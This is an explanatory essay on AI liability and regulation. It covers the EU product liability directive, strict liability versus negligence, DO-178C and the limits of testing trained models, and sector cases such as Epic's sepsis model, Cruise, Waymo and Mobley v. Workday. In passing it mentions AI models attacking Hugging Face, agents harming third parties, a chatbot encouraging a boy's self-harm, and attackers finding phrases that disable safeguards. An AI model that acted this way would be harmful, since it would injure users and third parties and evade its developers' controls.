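The EU's 2024 product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or a company supplies it online. The directive updates common EU rules that date from 1985, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. Its preamble lists AI systems as one example of software, alongside operating systems and apps. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

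The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier versions of a chatbot stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

A product is defective under the directive if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, the needs of the people it is meant for and any ability to go on learning after its release. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets help in several steps:

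1. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
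3. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult because the product is technically complex, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. Under the preamble, claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. In the self-harm example, the family could use the chat logs to demand the developer's test results. If those results did not explain the replies, the family could rely on the fourth step, and the remaining uncertainty would count mainly against the developer.

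A company can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If a developer learned after release that long conversations weakened its chatbot's safeguards, but did nothing, it would have little defence.

The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination, breaches of privacy by themselves, or damage to property used only for business. Only individuals can claim. If an AI agent deletes a company's accounts, or a hiring system rejects an applicant because of her age, the victim must rely on other laws.

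It also keeps a version of the problem in *Winter*, because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have written minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could cite that case, and the user could reply that the software is meant to produce safe answers, so European courts will have to decide which argument prevails.

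The directive treats AI as ordinary and constrains it more as a result. Software's legal position had been uncertain and often lenient, and the EU ended that for all software, including AI. The rules on complexity and learning were written with AI in mind, but they would also help someone injured by a complicated medicine or medical device.

### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission had also proposed an AI-specific law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sued under national negligence law, where the claimant has to show fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its campaign to simplify EU law.

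The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents revived the idea of AI liability rules. On 22 October 2026, the parties that normally support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, split over the idea in the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Socialists called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative and whose maker has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

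The Commission agrees with Kokalari. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. However, Axel Voss, who belongs to the same centre-right group as Kokalari, is among the members who see gaps in the law, according to Jahangir's guest Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

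The AI Act can't fill the gap van Sparrentak has in mind, because it lets regulators fine companies but gives victims no right to compensation. Her comparison with a phone charger, though, supports a rule the EU is about to have. If a chatbot sold after 9 December injures a consumer, the developer will be liable much as the charger's maker would be. A new liability law would matter for the cases that product law leaves out, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face is a company, and the models that attacked it were still being tested. Either fact would have ruled out a claim under the product directive. Van Sparrentak wants the new law to cover testing and development, where the comparison with a charger is much weaker.

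### Adjusting the old rules or imposing strict liability

Herbosch thinks today's AI agents resemble traditional products closely enough for existing doctrine to handle them with a few adjustments. The developer chooses the data, the training and the safeguards, so it can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost and should usually be liable. But someone who understands a tool's limits and uses it recklessly, such as a doctor who treats a patient based solely on a chatbot's analysis, should be liable instead.

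One of the adjustments borrows from medical malpractice law. When nobody can tell whether better treatment would have saved a patient, some courts award damages in proportion to the chance that the doctor's mistake took away. Suppose a model scans 1,000 people with tumours and misses 80 of them, and a carefully built model would have missed 50. Each miss causes $1 million of harm. Carelessness is responsible for 30 of the 80 misses, or 37.5%. A patient normally has to show that carelessness more likely than not caused the injury, so all 80 would lose. Under the malpractice rule, each would receive $375,000.

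| Rule | A careless developer pays | A careful developer pays | Saving from being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence with ordinary proof | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence with proportional damages | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |
| Strict liability | $80 million | $50 million | $30 million |

In this example, proportional damages and strict liability reward care equally, but only strict liability makes the developer pay for the 50 misses that no amount of care would have prevented. It does so even if doctors working alone would have missed 100 tumours. That could keep a life-saving tool off the market. Herbosch warns about this effect because the later benefits of early AI systems go largely to people who never paid for them.

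Proportional damages are hard to apply in practice because the court has to know both the model's actual error rate and the rate that careful development would have achieved. The developer holds the records behind the first rate, and the second belongs to a model that may never have existed. Under strict liability the court needs neither rate, so the case for it is strongest when records are poor or the court can't establish the second rate.

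Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. The example suggests that negligence can still give companies the right incentive to take care, provided that proof is possible. But it leaves victims to bear the remaining harm. While a patient stands to gain from the scan, a company whose computers an agent damages never chose to take that risk.

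Herbosch also accepts some strict liability. He suggests that courts could treat poor training data that makes an agent perform badly as equivalent to a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer liable without proof of carelessness. This is a larger change than the word "adjustment" implies, since it would move many harmful outputs from the lenient category to the strict one. Courts would also have to distinguish bad data from the ordinary limits of machine learning. In the self-harm case, they would have to decide whether a developer that trained on millions of forum posts had used bad data because some of the posts romanticised suicide.

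Anat Lior also argues for strict liability in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), but by analogy with employers. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully, and Lior would apply the same principle to the people and companies that AI systems act for. The analogy is incomplete because an employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrong, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for an AI system to be careless.

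In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin observe that the law often judges people by an objective standard and ignores what was in their minds. A driver who does his best is still negligent if a reasonable driver would have done better. Courts could hold AI systems to objective standards, either reasonable care or strict liability, without having to find an intention in the model. The people and companies that design, deploy or use the systems would be responsible for the result.

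If a court took the reasonable-care version literally, it could judge the chatbot's replies to the boy directly. It would ask whether a reasonable person in the same conversation would have encouraged him, so the family would not have to find the engineer's mistake or the flaw in the weights. The developer would still not be liable for every bad outcome, since a boy might hurt himself even if every reply was sensible. The approach works less well where no human standard exists. No person can read a million medical records in an hour, so a court would struggle to say how many errors are acceptable when an AI system does.

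## Can software safety standards be applied to trained models?

A company can release a photo app without showing anyone how it built or tested it, so treating AI like a photo app would impose few requirements. Software for aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants has to meet much stricter engineering standards. Someone who considers AI ordinary software could reasonably argue that it should meet those standards too, at least where lives depend on it.

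### Why regulators look beyond test results

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. Earlier models had hardware locks that blocked the beam when the settings were unsafe, but the manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Ordinary testing could easily miss two of the software's faults. One appeared only if the operator corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds, and the other let the machine skip a safety check on every 256th pass through a routine.

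Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found that the company had documented its software poorly and had largely left software errors out of its safety analysis. They warned that fixing individual bugs would not make such a machine safe.

Regulators of critical software now expect evidence of how developers built it, as well as test results. The main standards are IEC 62304 for medical software and DO-178C, which dates from 2011, for aircraft software. DO-178C has more detailed rules about individual lines of code, so it is easier to compare with a trained model.

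### From a requirement to a line of code

Suppose engineers are writing software that warns pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. Under DO-178C, they would go through these steps:

1. They work out what could happen if the software failed. If a failure could bring down the aircraft, the software is Level A and has to meet 71 objectives. If the effect would be minor, it is Level D and has to meet 26.
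2. They write requirements that a programmer can turn into code without guessing. For example, the warning must sound if the wheels are not locked down, the aircraft is below 500 feet and its speed is below 160 knots.
3. They trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and then trace the code back to the requirements. If a line serves no requirement, they must remove it or justify it.
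4. They run the tests and measure which code the tests exercised. At Level A, they must show that each condition can change the result by itself. The warning needs four such tests: one in which all three conditions hold, and three in which a different condition fails each time.
5. They store every version and record the reason for each change. The traces show them which tests to repeat.

These steps let an inspector check why each line of code exists and whether anyone has tested it, but they can't fix a bad requirement. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, much as its designers had specified, and contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

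### The same steps for a trained model

Now suppose the engineers want to use a trained model that finds the runway in images from a camera on the aircraft.

| Step | Wheels-up warning | Runway model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Engineers ask what happens if the warning fails | Engineers ask what happens if the model reports a runway that isn't there |
| Requirements | One rule covers every combination of wheels, height and speed | Engineers can set a target error rate, but can't define a runway for every possible image |
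| Tracing | A reader can point to the line that checks the height | Nobody can point to the weights that tell a runway from a road |
| Test coverage | Four tests exercise every condition | A single image runs almost all the code |
| Change control | Engineers retest the parts that a change affects | Engineers can store every version, but have to retest everything after retraining |
| Incident records | A log can lead to the faulty line | A log can lead to better training data, which may or may not fix the fault |

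Engineers train a model to recognize runways because they can't write down what a runway looks like in fog, snow and low sun. If they could, they could program the rule themselves. For the same reason, they can't write adequate requirements for the model. They collect examples instead, but the examples don't specify what the model should do with an image unlike any of them.

Coverage fails in a less obvious way. The code that runs a model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, whatever the image, so a tester could report nearly complete coverage after one photograph taken in sunshine without knowing how the model performs in fog. Research into how models work internally may eventually restore some of the tracing, but it can't yet support a check like the one in step 3.

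Change control carries over best to trained models when the company that uses a model also controls it. The weights normally stay fixed after training until the developer changes them, so an airline could certify one version and keep it. But a hospital that uses a chatbot over the internet may not know when the developer has replaced the underlying model.

Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, finds that basic traceability duties in computer security are hard to meet with language models. The remedies include surrounding the model with other systems and not using it for some tasks. The first could work for the runway model. Engineers could write a conventional program that compares the model's answer with the airport's position on a map and alerts the pilot if the two disagree, then take that program through every step of DO-178C. This method requires an independent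 definition of a safe answer, which is much harder to write for a chatbot talking to a distressed teenager.

These difficulties apply much less to a model that helps write the aircraft's software than to one that runs on the aircraft. If a model writes the code for the wheels-up warning, engineers can still trace and test every line as if a person had written it.

### How many tests are enough?

Without the middle steps, a developer has to rely much more on testing. Suppose a model fails at random in an average of one in 10,000 trials. Its chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure is 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 5%. A developer whose model has passed 30,000 trials without failing can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 10,000.

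A developer needs about 3/*p* failure-free trials to show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below *p*. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about 30,000 trials, or about 47,000 if the model fails once during the test.

Testing a tumour-detection model on 30,000 scans would be realistic if doctors already knew which patients had tumours. Aviation software would need far more testing, because a failure that could destroy an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. No one can run such a test, so aviation regulators rely on the other steps of DO-178C. Several of those steps can't be applied to a trained model, and testing can't replace them at this level of safety.

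A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day could pass the 30,000-trial test and still give almost 10,000 harmful answers daily.

The arithmetic also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will handle in use. This is roughly true for a model that reads medical scans if the hospital keeps the same scanners and sees similar patients. Nobody can draw such a sample for a general-purpose chatbot, because its users keep finding new things to ask. A test made up of homework questions would reveal little about how well the chatbot answers medical ones.

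Attackers violate the assumption completely, because they search for inputs that make a model fail. Suppose a phrase disables a model's safeguards but would turn up by chance once in a trillion conversations. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who found it could use it every time and publish it for others. Conventional software also has attackers, but its engineers can often find the faulty line and show that they have fixed it. A developer who retrains a model to resist one phrase still has to check whether a slightly different one works.

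### Accuracy and consistency

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested whether leading models can answer easy questions correctly every time. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each of 18 models every question six times.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small differences in accuracy led to large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

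If errors struck at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers right in a row only 61% of the time. The leading models do better because their errors concentrate on particular questions. Testers can miss these errors even when they ask a similar question. When one of the top 12 models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four questions and got the other three right on all six tries. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined.

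A common shortcut in software testing is less reliable for trained models. An engineer who tests an aircraft's wheels-up warning at 300 feet doesn't also have to test it at 301, because the same line of code handles both heights. The engineer tests one ordinary value and the values near the limit. With a trained model, three correct answers are much weaker evidence that it will correctly answer a fourth question that looks almost the same.

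Test results may not carry over to another setting of the same model either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right 67.6% of the time when it reasoned at length, but 35.3% at its low-effort setting. A company that switches to the low-effort setting needs to test the model again, even though the weights are the same.

The results exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. The results also do not show that people are more reliable. People working without calculators or other aids answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models achieved on a single try. The researchers did not measure how consistently people answer repeated or slightly altered questions.

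### What standards written for AI add

The best-known international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, sets rules for how a company manages its AI systems but leaves the model's performance to the company. To be certified, a company must assess the risks of its AI systems and audit itself. According to DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, senior managers must also regularly review the arrangements, and the company must remove the causes of any failure to comply. The standard lists specific controls, but these are not mandatory.

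The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary and offers no certificate. It divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A company using it would decide who is responsible, describe how people will use the system, test for the risks the company has found, and act on the results. The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

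These documents keep the parts of safety engineering that still work for trained models, such as hazard analysis and incident records, and add matters that DO-178C leaves out, including bias and the quality of training data. But neither sets a maximum error rate or provides a substitute for tracing requirements to code. DO-178C also regulates a process, but one that produces detailed evidence about a specific piece of software. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly evidence about the company, which could follow every procedure and still release a model that misses too many tumours.

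### Why the European standards were late

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose, without specifying how accurate that is. Technical standards are supposed to supply concrete ways to meet such requirements, according to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. A company doesn't have to follow these standards, but if it does, regulators presume that it complies with the matching parts of the act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has checked that the standard accurately reflects the act and listed it in the EU's official journal.

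The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that they missed their first two deadlines, in April and August 2025.

Some of the causes were procedural. The Commission made its request more than a year before the EU published the final act, so the experts began writing standards for a law that was still changing. The two bodies also work by consensus among national members, companies and civil society groups.

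European product standards usually deal with physical safety, but, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out, the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Engineers can agree on how strong a machine guard must be, but they have no special authority to decide how large a gap the law should allow between a hiring system's error rates for men and women.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced what they called exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A small group of experts would complete the six most delayed drafts. If national members approved a draft at the consultation stage, the two bodies would skip the final vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version.

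Haste made an existing complaint more serious. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had questioned whether the standards bodies were working openly and inclusively (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). In November 2026 the ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters more here than for a standard on machine guards, because the experts are helping to decide what protection people get against discrimination.

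The first finished standard, EN 18286, covers how a provider manages quality. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and in October it was still the only finished standard. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity went out for consultation in May, and CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* schedules the cybersecurity standard for publication in January 2027. So Europe, too, has begun with a standard for the company's procedures, while much of the technical guidance is unfinished.

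The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble attributes the postponement to missing standards and guidance and to the late appointment of national authorities. It argues that keeping the original schedule would have raised costs too much.

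A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new dates can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. Authorities will therefore have to decide when retraining counts as a significant change. For conventional software they could start by comparing two versions of the code, but comparing two sets of weights reveals little about which behaviour has changed.

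Critics of early regulation can fairly cite this episode, since the EU set deadlines for duties before anyone had agreed how to meet them. The episode is weaker evidence that the duties are impossible to meet, because several causes of the delay were unrelated to how models work.

### Licensing the engineers

If nobody can write a complete standard for the model, a government could regulate the people who build it. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. They would complete standard training, follow binding technical and ethical rules, and risk losing their livelihood if their work fell below a minimum standard. Sharma argues that engineers currently either lack the skill to build better systems or work for companies that tell them not to. A profession with its own duties would give them grounds to refuse those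 instructions.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of tools for diagnosing patients and predicting the spread of the disease, and built and released some of them within four weeks. Later reviews found basic errors in training and testing and concluded that none of the tools was ready for patients. Licensing could plausibly have helped, because competent engineers already knew how to avoid many of these errors, for example by testing a model on patients whose data it had not learned from.

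Licensing engineers would help less with failures that no engineer knows how to prevent. A court can judge a surgeon against the accepted practice of other surgeons, but much of the equivalent practice for frontier models does not exist yet. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 partly because the field had no settled body of knowledge. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Demand was weak because few employers required the licence, so the low number is poor evidence of what a compulsory licence would achieve.

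Licensing also restricts entry to a field, which tends to raise pay and prices and could favour large companies that can afford the training. It is also unclear who would need a licence, since hundreds of people may work on a frontier model and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. A government could require one licensed engineer to approve each release, as many countries do for bridges, but that engineer would have to sign without being able to check the model's reasoning the way a colleague can check a bridge calculation.

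### Is it arbitrary to single out AI?

Most consumer software has never had to meet a standard like DO-178C. Arkoudas sees no good reason to treat AI differently, since ordinary software errors have done far more damage. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. He accepts strict rules for software that controls reactors or aircraft, but wants each industry to have rules for its own problems. He thinks a single agency for all "risky" AI would be as impractical as one for all risky code.

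Total damage is a poor way to compare ordinary software with trained models, because banks, hospitals and airlines have run on ordinary software for decades and it has had far more chances to fail. Arkoudas's argument is stronger for low-risk uses. If a model that sorts holiday photos can do no more harm than a conventional program that sorts them, its opacity is no reason to regulate it more strictly.

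The EU has moved slightly in his direction. The 2026 regulation takes AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and puts it under machinery law. But the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law, because the EU still considers bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency inherent risks of AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* argues that existing law is insufficient partly because this lack of transparency makes it hard to tell whether a system treated a job applicant unfairly.

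This argument is strongest for critical software, where trust depends on the steps that a trained model can't complete. An aviation regulator that refused to let the runway model land an airliner would be treating it like any other software that lacked the same evidence. In such fields, treating trained models as ordinary software comes close to banning them. Companies that want to use them there need a new, AI-specific standard that accepts other kinds of evidence.

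They could argue that regulators already trust pilots on the basis of exams, supervised flying and regular checks, even though nobody can trace a pilot's brain to a requirement either. An examiner can test a small sample of situations because a pilot who handles three crosswind landings well will probably handle a fourth. The results from Kelly and colleagues are a reason to doubt that models generalise so dependably, although a long record of supervised use might overcome that doubt for a narrow model.

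Low-risk software is harder to separate from critical software when one model does both jobs. Under DO-178C, the level of scrutiny depends on what the software does in a particular aircraft. A chatbot's developer can't specify a single use, because the same model may help a child with homework and a doctor with a prescription. A hospital knows how its doctors use the chatbot, but it doesn't have the training data and test records that a safety assessor would want to see.

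## Do sector regulators already have the powers they need?

Aviation regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft if they don't receive the required evidence about its software. Regulators in other fields have different powers over AI, such as approving medical devices and punishing deceptive advertising. If these powers are adequate, a country can govern most uses of AI without an AI law.

### Medicine

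Since 1976, American companies have needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Most companies get permission by showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which often requires no clinical trial.

These rules were designed for devices that change little after the FDA clears them. A company had to apply again before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which suits a pacemaker better than a model that its developer wants to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The company describes the changes, how it will test them and what could go wrong.

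For example, the maker of a model that finds tumours might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. Under the plan, a new version could go straight to hospitals only if it found at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. The 2022 provision applies to every kind of device, so Congress dealt with retraining without writing an AI-specific rule.

By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, most of them for reading medical images. Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *JAMA Health Forum* that companies had recalled 60 of 950 such devices. Many of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. So FDA clearance is weaker evidence that a device works well than many patients probably assume.

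One of the most widely used medical models never went through this process. Epic, which supplies electronic records systems to many American hospitals, included in them a model that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them.

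The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those patients, about one in eight, had sepsis. It missed another 1,709 cases, two-thirds of the total. Given a patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

A later study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) suggests that the model could look better than it was because it was partly detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. Its ranking was right 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 53% of the time when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

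The Michigan researchers needed only the scores from Epic's proprietary model and the patients' records to test it, and didn't need to know how it worked. A regulator could have demanded the same data before hospitals used the model. The obstacle was partly an exemption that Congress created in 2016 for software that advises health professionals, as long as they can independently review the basis for the advice. A doctor who sees only a score can't do that, and in 2022 the FDA issued guidance that treats sepsis alarms as devices. The FDA can evaluate such software, since it authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, in 2024, but it has not publicly required Epic to apply for permission. Epic revised its model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

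### Driving

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers and write traffic laws. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet those standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect.

Driverless cars don't fit this division because the driver is part of the vehicle. Federal standards cover brakes and airbags but not how well a car drives itself, so a driverless car with a steering wheel and pedals needs no federal approval. States can require permits, as California does. But when police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to give a ticket to. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice to the company instead.

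NHTSA adapted an old power more quickly. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, using its authority to investigate defects. The order proved useful after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

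The best peer-reviewed safety evidence comes from Kusano and colleagues (2025), who compared 56.7 million miles of Waymo's driverless trips with the records of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Because serious crashes are rare, the true reduction in them could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%. The researchers worked for Waymo, but the crash reports they used are public.

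The data can't yet show whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths. The death rate on American roads is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. By the 3/*p* rule for failure-free trials, where *p* is the death rate per mile, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars do better. Waymo's record can't establish that another company's software is safe. NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate a company's crash rate if it keeps its mileage secret.

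Good averages can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus, including several after Waymo updated the software to prevent it. Waymo issued a recall that December. NHTSA had the power to investigate, but it had lost more than a quarter of its staff in the first half of the year, including members of its small office for automated vehicles.

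### Credit

Since the 1970s, American law has required a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific reasons, at least if the applicant asks. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. With a traditional scorecard, the reasons are easy to find. If an applicant lost 40 points for missed payments and 15 for a short time in her job, the missed payments were the main reason.

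Trained models make it harder to say why an applicant was refused. Suppose a model refuses only applicants who have both a recent missed payment and less than a year in their job. Fixing either problem would have got them the loan, so neither is the main reason. Real models combine hundreds of factors, and the standard methods for estimating how much each one contributed to a decision can produce different rankings.

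The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 that a model's complexity doesn't excuse them from giving accurate reasons for its decisions. If a lender can't give those reasons, it can't lawfully use the model to make those decisions. This is an ordinary rule, but it is stricter about opacity than most proposals written for AI.

States can enforce credit law too. Massachusetts relied on existing law when it alleged that the student lender Earnest's underwriting model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million over the allegations.

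### Hiring and *Mobley v. Workday*

Employers generally don't have to tell applicants why they were rejected, but federal law forbids discrimination in hiring. Since 1971, that ban has covered tests that exclude one group much more often than another without a good business reason, even if nobody intended that result. Lawyers call this disparate impact.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use screening software from Workday. He alleges that all of them rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

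Workday argued that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) and saw "no need to wait for a legislative fix". The statutes count an employer's agents as employers, and the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that customers let Workday's software reject applicants for them.

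Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly programs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know, so they haven't discriminated intentionally, and if the vendor weren't liable, nobody would be. Lin also found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes an automated agent from a human one. In 1982, an appeals court had held a benefits administrator liable for using tables that paid men more than women. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

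In May 2025 Lin let people over 40 join the age claim as a group, a step that required Mobley to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026 she let a claim proceed that the software can screen out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the claims and says its tools look only at qualifications.

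No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it, and that applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

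The comparison between employers proves little, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected, with or without AI. The missing age data is a more serious problem. If 30% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones passed a screen, a court would have a reason to look closer, but nobody can calculate those rates without the applicants' ages. Lin will hear the motions in March 2027.

Applicants can't easily find out whether software scored them. Claims Journal cites this as one possible reason why there have been few such lawsuits, although surveys suggest that more than 80% of American employers use AI in hiring. A federal agency could investigate without waiting for an applicant to sue. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission backed Mobley in 2024, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The commission then began closing the ones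 it had, although the law that private plaintiffs rely on did not change.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado tried to deal with such decisions through a single law, its 2024 AI Act, which required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Employers would have needed risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

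StateScoop reports that in a special session in August 2025, legislators postponed the act's effective date from February to June 2026. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the act in April 2026. It argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). The state's attorney general had joined the request to pause the case.

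Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the general duty to prevent discrimination. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job or a home. Someone who gets a bad outcome can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person review the decision, as far as is commercially reasonable. Using software is no defence to a discrimination claim, and courts must divide liability between the software's developer and its user according to fault.

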